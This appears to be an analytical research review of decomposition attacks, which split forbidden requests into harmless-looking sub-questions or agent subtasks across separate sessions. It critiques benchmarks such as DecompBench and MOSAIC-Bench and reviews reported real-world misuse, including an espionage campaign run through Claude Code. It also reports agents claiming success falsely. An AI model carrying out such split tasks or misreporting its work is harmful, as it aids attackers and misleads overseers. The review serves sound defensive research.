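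The company may also connect its model to search tools, private data or a long-term memory that the attacker can't copy. A closed model with these resources could answer sub-questions that an equally capable open model could not. The experiments described here mostly tested models without them, so they don't measure how much these resources add.

Two models with complementary skills may be able to help each other even if neither is better overall. For example, an open model might know more facts, while a closed one reasons more consistently over a long task. A possible case is the hacking-script experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which Mixtral improved from 10.8% to 17.7% with help from Claude 3 Haiku, which never scored above 10.8% by itself. But refusals lowered Haiku's own score, so it may have been the better programmer. The gain is also only about 1.6 times its standard error.

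The BSD results don't clearly show complementary skills either. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88% with Gemini 2.5's help, up from 68% alone. But the best jailbreak got 88.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without drawing on a second model's knowledge, so the pair probably did no better than Gemini would have done alone if it hadn't refused. The evidence would be more convincing if a pair scored higher than either of its models alone with refusals removed.

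Brown and colleagues also suggest that a weak attacker model can stand in for a person without expertise. If so, the uplift for Qwen2.5-7B would still be informative, because human novices have not become more capable as open models have improved. But a novice can also download a strong open model, so the useful baseline is a person with the best available open model, who could score far above a small model's 30% on the BSD questions.

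An attacker can also use the target's answers to improve their own model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* found that training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers narrowed the gap between them on harmful tasks by about 40%, while training on textbooks or the open model's own answers achieved little.

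## Whether stronger target models give the attacker more

Developers train models to answer ordinary questions more accurately and completely, which may also help an attacker whose sub-questions look ordinary. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* supports this argument with a theorem, an experiment on small models trained from scratch, and a comparison of eight existing models. A larger model may return pieces of harmful knowledge in a more complete and precise form that is easier to combine, but only if those pieces are already scattered through its training data.

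A more capable model may also be better at recognising what a sub-question is for, and this would work against the attacker.

### The risk-transfer theorem

The theorem compares the target with an ideal model that has learned the training data perfectly, so that each possible answer to a question is exactly as likely as the data imply. Suppose an attacker sends *k* sub-questions in separate conversations and a composer turns the answers into a final text. Let *R* be the probability that this text is forbidden when the target supplies the answers, and *R*\* the probability when the ideal model does. Then

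|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ / 2).

Δ is the target's excess loss per answer. A model's loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer, so a model that finds the answer surprising has a high loss. If *P* is the target's probability for answer *x* to question *q*, and *P*\* the ideal model's, then

Δ = average of [ln *P*\*(*x* | *q*) − ln *P*(*x* | *q*)],

taken over answers that the ideal model would give.

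The proof starts with Δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the target answers each question separately, the divergences for *k* answers add up to *k*Δ. The composer can't increase this total, since it only processes the answers it receives. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given divergence, which gives the bound its square root.

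With five sub-questions and Δ = 0.02, the bound is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the ideal model's answers would lead to a forbidden text 60% of the time, the target's answers would do so between 38% and 82% of the time. With Δ = 0.4, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Long replies make the bound much weaker, because Δ is summed over the whole answer. Suppose the target's excess loss is 0.01 per token, meaning that it typically gives each token about 1% less probability than the ideal model does. Δ then reaches 0.4, where the bound no longer rules anything out, after 40 tokens, or one or two sentences. For the bound to be useful on a 500-token reply, the excess loss would have to stay below 0.0008 per token. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, another standard result, gives a bound that never quite reaches 1, but at Δ = 0.4 it still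 allows a gap of 0.93.

The researchers don't report the excess loss of any real model. In their main experiment, they asked the target models for answers of one to three sentences, and the bound is probably too loose to be informative even for many answers that short. It is more useful as a description of how risk could carry over from the training data than as a way to calculate that risk.

The theorem also doesn't prove that risk rises with scale. Suppose *R*\* is 0.3, a weak model has a bound of 0.5, and a strong one has a bound of 0.1. The strong model's risk lies between 0.2 and 0.4, while the weak model's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If the weak model's risk were 0.6, improving the model would make the attack less successful. If the training data don't contain the necessary pieces, *R*\* is low, and a better model's risk moves closer to it.

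The theorem also assumes that excess loss does not increase as models get larger. This is reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text, but developers then train it to refuse some questions and to answer others better than typical text does. Both kinds of training move the target away from the ideal model. A target that refuses a sub-question assigns very little probability to the answers in the data, so its excess loss is high and we can learn almost nothing about it from the bound. As stated, the theorem covers only static decomposition.

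### Learning from scattered facts

The second piece of evidence comes from an experiment that withheld harmless instructions from the training data. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B break each of 100 entries from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, into separate facts. They added the facts to a collection of ordinary web text but left out the original instructions. They then trained small three-layer models on the result, varying only the width of the layers, from 32 to 512 units, and measured each model's loss per token on the complete instructions.

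Wider models had a lower loss on the withheld instructions. This could be because wider models predict all text better, so the experiment needs a control. The paper describes its control in two incompatible ways.

According to the main text, the control consists of 100 different WikiHow instructions, whose facts the researchers also added to the training text. The loss was higher on the control instructions than on the original set, and the difference grew with width. But if the training text included the facts for both sets, the difference can't show what the facts contributed. The original instructions may be easier to predict, especially for wider models.

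The appendix describes a more useful design, which would give the result a quite different meaning. One group of models trains on the facts from set A and another on the facts from set B, and both are tested on the instructions from set A. The second group has no relevant facts, so the difference between the two groups measures how much the facts help, and its growth with width would support the paper's argument.

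Even the better design would leave open the possibility that the facts help only because they share wording with the withheld instructions. Gemma was told to preserve every important name, quantity, tool and ordering of steps, so much of the distinctive wording appears in both. After reading several facts about proofing bread dough at 27 degrees, a model will assign those words a higher probability in a recipe, whether or not it can put the steps together. Also testing facts that use the same vocabulary but relate the terms wrongly would help to separate the effect of familiar wording from the model's ability to reconstruct the instructions.

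The experiment is also quite different from a decomposition attack, because it has no sub-questions or composer and the trained model has to predict the whole instruction itself. A second result provides the theoretical link. It guarantees that the probability of a forbidden output is at least e^(−*L*), where *L* is the total loss on one particular forbidden text. For a 50-token text with a loss of 2 per token, this guaranteed minimum is e^(−100), which is effectively zero. A falling loss can therefore show that a text is becoming easier to recover while the guaranteed minimum risk stays negligible.

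### Larger and smaller targets

The third experiment is the closest to a real attack. It compares targets on 600 harmful requests, each split into five sub-questions. A version of Qwen2.5 14B without refusals was the decomposer and composer throughout. Four judge models read the final texts from two targets, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that gave more practical help towards the harmful goal. A target won a request if at least three judges preferred its text.

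Larger models generally won against smaller ones within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The judges' agreement figures show roughly how lopsided the contests were. When the judges compared Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, they were unanimous on 75% of requests, but their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect. Both figures can be true only if one model received nearly all the votes, because judges who almost always prefer the same model will often agree by chance. The last column below applies this reasoning to each pair, giving a rough estimate that assumes the judges rarely agreed on a tie.

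| Pair | Requests with a winner | Unanimous | Estimated share of votes for the leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | 87% | 55% | 75–80% |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 80% | 47% | about 70% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | 96% | 75% | about 90% |
| Gemma 3 1B and 12B | 81% | 50% | 65–70% |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 73% | 39% | 50–60% |
| Gemma 3 1B and 27B | 84% | 56% | 70–75% |

The largest gaps involve the smallest models. It isn't surprising that a 32-billion-parameter model gives more useful answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The two larger Gemma models differed much less, which could mean that the benefit of size levels off. But the setup may also hide further gains, because a three-sentence limit leaves the target little room for additional information, and a 14-billion-parameter composer may not be able to use it.

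The researchers also had four judges score each text separately with StrongREJECT's formula. The average rose from 0.85 to 0.94 to 0.96 across the three Qwen3 models, and from 0.91 to about 0.95 for both larger Gemma models. The order matches the pairwise results, but the scores look suspiciously high. Qwen3 0.6B is one of the weakest chat models in use, and it is hard to believe that five short answers from it nearly fulfil most of 600 harmful requests. Depending on the judge, 69% to 90% of scores were the maximum. The experiment has no control in which the composer works without a target, so some of the 0.85 may come from the composer, even though it was told to add nothing of its own. Generous scoring may also have raised the average.

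Comparing texts in pairs is probably more reliable than scoring them one at a time. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, a judge that compared answers on each important subgoal agreed with experts 88% of the time, against 75% for a rubric that counted technical keywords. But simply choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 72% of the time. The judge also caught only 51% of deliberately inserted mistakes, though the rubric caught just 10.5%. The judges in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* were told to disregard length unless it added useful content, but a larger model could still win with extra detail that is wrong.

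Comparisons across model families are harder to interpret because they reflect both capability and willingness to answer. DeepSeek-Chat is far larger than any of the Qwen3 or Gemma 3 models in the test, but it did worse than Qwen3 8B and 32B and Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Its many outright refusals may explain this, but we can't tell from the win rates whether its answers were better when it did answer.

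The judges also had trouble ranking the strongest targets. When comparing Qwen3 32B with GPT-5.2, they were unanimous on 123 of the 600 requests and split three to one on 362, with a kappa of only 0.07. Independent votes should have produced many more even splits than the 65 that occurred. One judge may have consistently favoured a different model from the other three, which would make the majority vote depend heavily on which judges were on the panel.

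### Better answers or more suspicion

Panfilov and colleagues found that ordinary jailbreaks succeeded less often as target models became more capable. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can matter more than capability. Both findings come from attacks that openly pursue a harmful answer. Getting better at recognising such requests may help a model much less when it receives an isolated, neutrally worded sub-question.

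In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger models refused more sub-questions outright but still tended to win, because their better answers outweighed the extra refusals. Refusal rates were low, however, at most about 5%.

A stronger target model can help the attacker less than a weaker one if it refuses often. In the BSD biology experiment by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 declined many of the sub-questions, and the small attacker model gained only about half as much from it as from the older, less capable GPT-4o.

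Stronger target models can give an attacker more useful harmless answers, and this effect is easiest to see when the target rarely refuses. Jones and colleagues found that attackers succeeded more often with help from Claude 3 Opus than from the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports a similar effect when the attacker trains an open model on the target's answers instead of recombining them. Training on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmful tasks, while training on harmless answers from the later Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of it.

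Mei tested the opposing possibility on three Claude models, expecting the most capable one to be the most exploitable when a task was split across conversations. Instead, Opus 4.7 had the lowest average harm score, at 1.47, compared with 1.63 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.64 for Haiku 4.5. Opus often answered in ways that made the pieces hard to combine. When asked for the structure of a misleading opinion article, for example, it wrote one about a trivial topic such as pineapple on pizza. An attacker would get a usable outline but no material on the real subject.

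This is weak evidence, because the experiment had only four tasks and the differences were small. Repeating each condition 20 times makes the averages for those tasks more precise, but it doesn't show that the order would hold on other tasks. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, also served as the second judge. Opus may not have suspected anything, since a harmless example is a natural choice when a question doesn't specify a topic.

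The available data support the original claim only within a family of models that rarely refuse sub-questions, where a larger target usually gives the composer better material, as scored by judge models. The data don't establish the same trend for the most capable models of late 2026, whose developers can change how often they refuse independently of how much they know. Testing each target on the same sub-questions with and without its refusal training would separate the effect of refusals from the effect of knowledge.

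## Tests on agents that carry out tasks

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, query databases or send messages. When a decomposition attack targets an agent, the pieces are actions instead of questions, and their effects remain in the files and systems the agent works on. The attacker may not need a composer, because the last action completes the result.

Suppose an operator forbids an agent from booking a meeting room for a whole week. An attacker opens five separate conversations and asks for a different weekday in each. Each booking is allowed on its own, and the agent has no memory of the others, so the room ends up booked for the whole week.

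A program can check this result by reading the calendar, which is stronger evidence than a judge model's rating of a text. If the agent reports a booking that isn't in the calendar, the attack has failed. In several judge-scored experiments, the composer may have filled gaps from its own knowledge. It can't do that here because the target has to make every change itself.

### DecompBench

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav built DecompBench, the benchmark described in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, to test this kind of attack. Its 253 harmful tasks are set in a simulated company with a code repository, databases, cloud storage and a chat system. They fall into eight categories, and audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of the tasks.

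The researchers designed the tasks so they could be split. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps that depend on one another. Software filled in the steps from a list of 335 operations that are neutral by themselves, such as reading a table or posting a message. GPT-4o turned each completed diagram into a task description that states only the goal.

For the attack, GPT-4o also served as the decomposer. It received the task description and information about the company's systems, and wrote three to nine subtasks in advance, six on average. The agent received each subtask in a fresh conversation, but changes to the files and databases carried over from one subtask to the next.

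The table shows how often each agent refused the tasks and how often it fully completed them. A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |
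| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, so the attack had many refusals to get around. An attack has fewer to get around on the malicious tasks in *OpenAgentSafety*, an earlier benchmark, where GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder refused only 11% to 29%.

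Avoiding refusals explains only part of the gain from splitting. GPT-5-mini attempted about 30 whole tasks in each run and completed none. Qwen3-Coder completed 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse, but 33% of the split ones. Splitting therefore also seems to make the tasks easier, perhaps because the subtasks spell out steps that the whole description leaves to the agent. Harmless tasks of matching difficulty would help separate the two effects. *TACT-Bench* (2026) points out that AgentHarm, another benchmark, includes such counterparts so that researchers don't mistake inability for resistance to an attack.

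### How completion was checked and where tasks failed

Each task has about four checkpoints, conditions that the company's systems must meet after a successful attack. Fixed rules alone decide 74.9% of them, for example by checking for a particular database row. For another 13.3%, a program extracts a document or message and GPT-4o judges its content. GPT-4o decides the remaining 11.8% from the record of the agent's actions. One of the researchers agreed with 91% of GPT-4o's verdicts in a sample of 150.

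A task counts as completed only if every checkpoint passes. A judge model scores about one checkpoint per task on average, so many of the successes still depend partly on its judgment. The strict rule is sensible because some checkpoints seem to pass too easily. Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the whole tasks, yet 13.7% of the checkpoints passed. Most of the passed checkpoints must belong to tasks it refused, so either it did some of the work before refusing or the conditions already held at the start.

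Refusals account for 3% to 32% of the failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the rest to lack of capability. Misuse of a service, such as a malformed command, was the largest cause of capability failures for four of the seven agents, but no cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's capability failures. In 57% of the 198 GPT-5-mini capability failures they analysed, the first error came in the last third of the subtasks.

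In one failed attack, the agent had to get information from three simulated employees in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, which made all the later steps useless. The agent reported success throughout, but the final check found none of the required changes. A judge that relied on the agent's reports could have counted the attack as a success.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older, smaller models from the same companies. The newer models refused more often, but this explains only part of the gap. When they didn't refuse, they completed 58% and 50% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for the older models. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attribute this difference to overthinking. Caution could also explain some of it, since their scoring counts any failure without an explicit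 refusal as a lack of capability.

The results provide little evidence about misuse uplift. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals completed none of the whole tasks, which shows that they are hard for a weak model, but the researchers didn't test whether a weak model could complete the split tasks. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, completed more split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and its completion rate was only about 15 percentage points below the best closed agent's.

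### Harmless or only disguised

Three guard models, given each subtask without the original task or the other subtasks, labelled about 97% of the 1,522 subtasks harmless. Their labels are good evidence that the subtasks look harmless, but a subtask can look harmless because it hides what the agent will do.

In the meeting-room example, the attacker could instead have the agent save the instruction "book the room for the whole week" in a file, then ask it in a second subtask to follow the instruction in the file. The second request contains nothing forbidden, but fulfilling it breaks the rule in one step. A safeguard that opened the file would find the complete forbidden request. With the five single-day bookings, no file contains that request, and each booking would be acceptable even to someone who could read everything the agent used to make it.

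The single-day bookings are harmless subtasks, and the request to follow the file is a disguised subtask. An attack that relies on disguised subtasks resembles a split-prompt attack, because the target itself reassembles the forbidden instruction. Such an attack tests concealment more than decomposition, and a defender could stop it by checking the files that each action uses.

DecompBench disguises at least some of its subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues explain that a neutral operation can become openly harmful once it names a particular record and a false value, and that a safety filter readily refuses such a step. They therefore told the decomposer not to put the operation and the revealing details in the same subtask, and to supply the missing information through files. They don't report how many subtasks depend on this or how the agents respond without it, so it is unclear how much decomposition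 and concealment each contribute to the completion rates.

They adapted the two techniques from *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies both as "addition" rather than decomposition. Addition leaves the harmful task intact behind a layer of indirection. About 70% of the 365 tasks in that paper's benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, use addition and 30% use decomposition.

The two kinds had similar success rates, 73.2% for addition and 69.4% for decomposition, with margins of error of about 3 and 4 points. Narrower categories differed more, with a 76.8% success rate for hiding a harmful target behind a substitute name and 63.4% for a plain sequence of steps. Concealment may therefore help, but these attacks often worked without it. A language model chose the technique to suit each task, so the categories contain different tasks and the comparison between them is loose.

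An attack can also be a series of harmless steps followed by a harmful one. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 chains of actions in which only the last step reveals the purpose. Across eight agents in simulated environments, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, according to a judge model. On a subset of 390 chains, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single request for the last step, so most of the success didn't require the chain. The tested agents performed only the final step, because the attack supplied the earlier ones as an invented conversation history. On 32 tasks with real tools, where the attacker had less information about the system, the success rate was 35.5%.

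*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) is the clearest test of openly described steps. It contains 199 series of three routine programming requests that each state the code change to make and together introduce a security flaw. The researchers ran an exploit program against the live application and kept a series only if the exploit failed after the first two changes and worked after the third.

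Nine coding agents produced an exploitable application in 53% to 86% of the series and refused only twice across all the runs. Scoring did not use a judge model. Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 of the successful exploits by hand, and all worked.

Four of the agents also received the whole change as a single request and produced the flaw 0% to 20% of the time. The two Claude models mostly refused. The two OpenAI models mostly wrote a safer version without refusing, and DecompBench's scoring would count that kind of caution as a lack of capability. In some of the refusals, the models described the single request as explicitly asking for a vulnerability. If the single request was more openly harmful than the three separate ones, part of the difference in results comes from wording.

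These rates also don't apply to programming requests in general, because Steinberg and Gal kept only about half of roughly 400 candidate series. They do show that an agent can cause harm by following steps that openly describe what it is supposed to do.

### When no safeguard has the whole context

Lin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that agents are vulnerable because their safeguards are divided. A safeguard may check an action using only the current conversation, even when the action involves a file that came from another agent several days earlier. Systems rarely record who created a file and why. Lin and colleagues call this missing history the provenance gap.

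The attack uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that doesn't refuse requests to split a forbidden task into up to three parts. It splits those parts again, up to four levels deep, until a simulated check accepts each one. The target carries out the parts in separate sessions that share files, and a final session combines the results. An attempt succeeds only if the target accepts every step and a check of the final files confirms the forbidden outcome.

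They compared the attack with five others on 53 tasks, giving all of them the same limits on turns and tool use:

| Target model | Context-fractured attack | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 56.6% (Crescendo) |
| GPT-5-nano | 20.1% | 7.6% (TAP) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9% | 35.9% (role-play) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 58.4% (TAP) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.4% | 19.5% (role-play) |
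| Mistral Small 3.2 | 37.1% | 52.8% (TAP) |

The attack beat the others on five of the six targets, although it led by only one point on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 28 points over the best existing attacks, but 28 points is the lead over Crescendo on Gemini 2.5 Pro. TAP did better than Crescendo on that model, trailing the attack by 18 points.

Most of the tasks are ordinary requests, such as adding up a month's spending or finding a well-rated restaurant in Paris, though the paper describes them as data theft. They are forbidden only because the target's instructions prohibit it from outputting exact values from its input files. An artificial rule is a reasonable way to study the mechanism safely, but it doesn't test the refusals that models learn in safety training. Six of the tasks are sums whose numbers all appear in the question, so a correct answer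 need not reveal anything from the files.

Success also depended on the design of the system around the target. It was 72% when the agents worked in a fixed order and 81% when they worked in a group chat with an adviser. Adding an agent that could veto unsafe actions left it at 79%. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* also tested several designs and found that the same model could go from refusing a task to complying when only the division of work changed.

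These results don't establish that using separate sessions causes the attack to succeed. Lin and colleagues showed that Crescendo becomes less effective when they remove its early turns, but that finding is about Crescendo rather than this attack. A direct test would be to run the same subtasks in one continuous conversation and compare the results with those from separate sessions.

Steinberg and Gal ran that test on their programming requests. When the agent kept all three requests in memory, the attack's success rate fell by 23 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT-5.4. It barely changed for the Gemini and Kimi agents. They conclude that memory closes about half of the gap between split and single requests, but by their figures it closes only 4% to 35% for the four GPT and Claude agents. With the full history, GPT-5.4 still produced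 an exploitable application in 60% of the series.

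## Misuse reported from deployed systems

Evidence on whether anyone uses decomposition attacks outside a laboratory comes from AI developers, who describe accounts they have banned, and from police and prosecutors, who describe what they found on a suspect's devices. These sources rarely publish full transcripts, and none gives the total number of attempts, so their reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

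The selection of published cases could overstate or understate the problem. Developers publish the cases they find striking, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. But a successful decomposition attack leaves only ordinary-looking requests, so the most effective attacks may never be reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) placed a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

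The reports usually show that many requests served one harmful goal. They seldom show that the model would have refused a single request for the whole goal, or that splitting the work avoided a refusal. People also split long jobs for reasons unrelated to refusals.

### Questions asked one at a time

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven people. The sheriff called the attack the first incident he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone build a particular device, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. Brown and colleagues use the case as their opening example of a decomposed task.

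If this was decomposition, Livelsberger did it manually. He asked ChatGPT a series of factual questions about fireworks, firearms and explosive materials, including what he could legally buy. According to TechSpot, he asked more than 17 questions within an hour, in plain English and without terms that could evade safeguards. Many people use search engines the same way. The published accounts don't suggest that he first asked for a complete plan and was refused.

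A Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter later put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT for *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). ChatGPT answered 21 in depth and refused one. The article doesn't describe a request for the whole plan, so it can't show how much splitting the plan into questions helped. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper that some of the content was plainly the kind a model should refuse. If she is right, part of the problem was that ChatGPT answered individual questions it should have refused, which better refusal training could address.

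ChatGPT probably added little beyond speed. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet, and Andrew Maynard, who studies technology at Arizona State University, found nothing in them that Livelsberger couldn't have got elsewhere. The reporter, however, got direct replies to all 22 questions in under eight minutes. Nearly a week after the explosion, investigators still could not say what had ignited the explosives, according to Scripps News' *Investigators*, so the early evidence doesn't connect any particular answer to the explosion.

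Police learned of the questions only afterwards. The Black Vault, a website that summarised the later police report, says investigators extracted the chat history from one of his phones.

Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports a similar allegation. Citing an initial review of chat logs, the state's attorney general said that a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the campus would be busiest. His summary gives the subjects of the questions but not their wording, so it is unclear whether each one looked harmless or the purpose was obvious.

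### Work that already comes in pieces

Brown and colleagues' second example is a scheme to get remote jobs under false identities, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025). The people behind it used ChatGPT to write résumés and cover letters for invented applicants, create fake referees and answer interview questions. After they were apparently hired, they used ChatGPT to do the work and to invent excuses for avoiding video calls. The activity resembled a scheme that Microsoft and Google had linked to North Korea, though OpenAI couldn't determine where the people were.

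According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers got past refusals by splitting the scheme into benign queries. OpenAI's account mentions neither refusals nor any attempt to avoid them by splitting. Honest applicants also work on their résumé, cover letter and interview preparation separately. One request could hardly have covered everything, because the interview questions and the work itself arrived only as the scheme progressed. Some pieces, such as the fake references and cover stories, were deceptive even on their own. ChatGPT might have refused to plan the entire fraud, but OpenAI reports no evidence either way.

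In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described "automation loops" that produced tailored résumés at scale for deceptive employment schemes. People seem to have divided the work, although programs later repeated parts of it. Repeating one step many times is different from splitting up a forbidden request. OpenAI identified dozens of accounts by investigating the schemes, but didn't say what first drew its attention to them. It also didn't estimate how much the model had helped, because it could observe only a small part of the operation.

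Anthropic's 2026 report contains several similar cases. In one, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent automatically divided the work of exploring foreign networks among many subagents, apparently so that they could work in parallel. The group also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each new session could resume with the accumulated context. An attacker trying to hide the purpose from the model would more likely start each session without that context.

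In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, probably for defence customers. Anthropic says these requests seemed "individually mundane", which made the activity hard to identify. Most of them looked harmless because procurement is mostly routine paperwork. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

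Misuse can be invisible in single conversations even when nobody has split a task into pieces to recombine later. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money from it was visible within any one exchange.

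### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the clearest report of a program splitting an attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group that it identified as Chinese state-sponsored. The group had built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A human operator chose a target organisation, and the system broke the operation into technical tasks for separate Claude sub-agents, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The system used the results to choose later requests, so this was a form of adaptive decomposition.

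Anthropic is less clear about which part of the system planned the attack. One passage describes Claude as the orchestrator that divided up the attack. The next describes Claude as carrying out tasks while the surrounding software tracked progress, moved the attack between phases and combined the results. If Claude divided the attack, at least one instance of it probably saw much more of the attack than the sub-agents did. Keeping the tasks separate would not explain why that instance cooperated.

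The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The pretext could make a whole operation seem legitimate, as well as its pieces, because security firms legally break into networks when the owners hire them to. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the pretext or the splitting alone, so their separate effects are unknown.

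Claude mainly contributed labour, and Anthropic estimates that it did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on the task. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

These figures don't measure how much Claude helped the hackers, because nobody knows what they would have achieved with another model or with none. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Claude's output also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check it.

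The attack's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Splitting may have hidden the purpose of each task, but it did not hide the volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second.

### Splitting to hide a purpose

The strongest evidence that splitting helped someone avoid refusals comes from a case in Anthropic's 2026 report. An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran, and broke the projects into "individually benign web-development requests". Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work across later, smaller sessions.

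This case allows a rough comparison between direct and fragmented requests, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments and doesn't say whether they belonged to the same projects as the direct requests. The actor also got help with a keylogger, which is hard to call a harmless component. A person seems to have split the requests, and Claude helped build and test the tools rather than run live operations. Anthropic says it banned the accounts but doesn't say how it found them.

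Intent is clearer in the case of a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members hid their software's purpose and split the work across several sessions so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. This suggests that Claude would often have refused the project if the group had stated it openly, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this directly.

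The same group also divided work in the ordinary way a manager would, having one instance of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code. The group already had hardware and expertise, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. Anthropic discovered the activity through its own investigations into suspected weapons development.

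Anthropic says the actors in all four of its weapons-development cases split their work to conceal it, but it describes how only for the Yemeni group. The Iranian malware case brings the total to five examples of apparently deliberate splitting among roughly three dozen case studies, not counting those about companies copying Claude's abilities. Because Anthropic selected the cases, the proportion is weak evidence about misuse in general. The five cases also provide little evidence of how well splitting works against the company's more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models, since none of them involved those models.

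Other actors in the report got around refusals differently. The operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording when Claude objected. A developer serving virologists built software that sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

The virologists' software somewhat resembles the attacks by Jones and colleagues, which also divided work between models according to what each would do. But it redirected whole requests instead of splitting them, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may use different models at different points in an operation.

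### Whether such attacks are already common

Brown and colleagues call decomposition attacks "common in practice". Their two main examples support the weaker claim that people pursue harmful goals through requests that can look ordinary one at a time. Such misuse is probably common, since people bring almost any long project to a model in pieces, but it doesn't follow that they often split requests to avoid refusals.

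One way to separate the two is to ask whether the person would have divided the work the same way if the model never refused anything. The job applicants probably would have, and so would Livelsberger. The Yemeni group would have had no reason to hide its purpose from the model, although it might still have used several sessions. The espionage campaign is harder to classify. An automated system needs separate tasks anyway, but Anthropic says presenting them as routine requests also hid the wider malicious context from Claude.

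Knowing why a user split up a task helps predict how they will respond when a developer improves its defences. A user who did it to avoid refusals is likely to try another method, but one who did it only for convenience may not notice the change.

The evidence shows that deliberate splitting happens, including in weapons development and probably in state espionage, but it isn't enough to estimate how often. None of these accounts describes a separate attacker model running the full procedure, as in the experiments. Such attacks may be rare because rewording a request or switching to a permissive model is easier, or they may be hard to detect.

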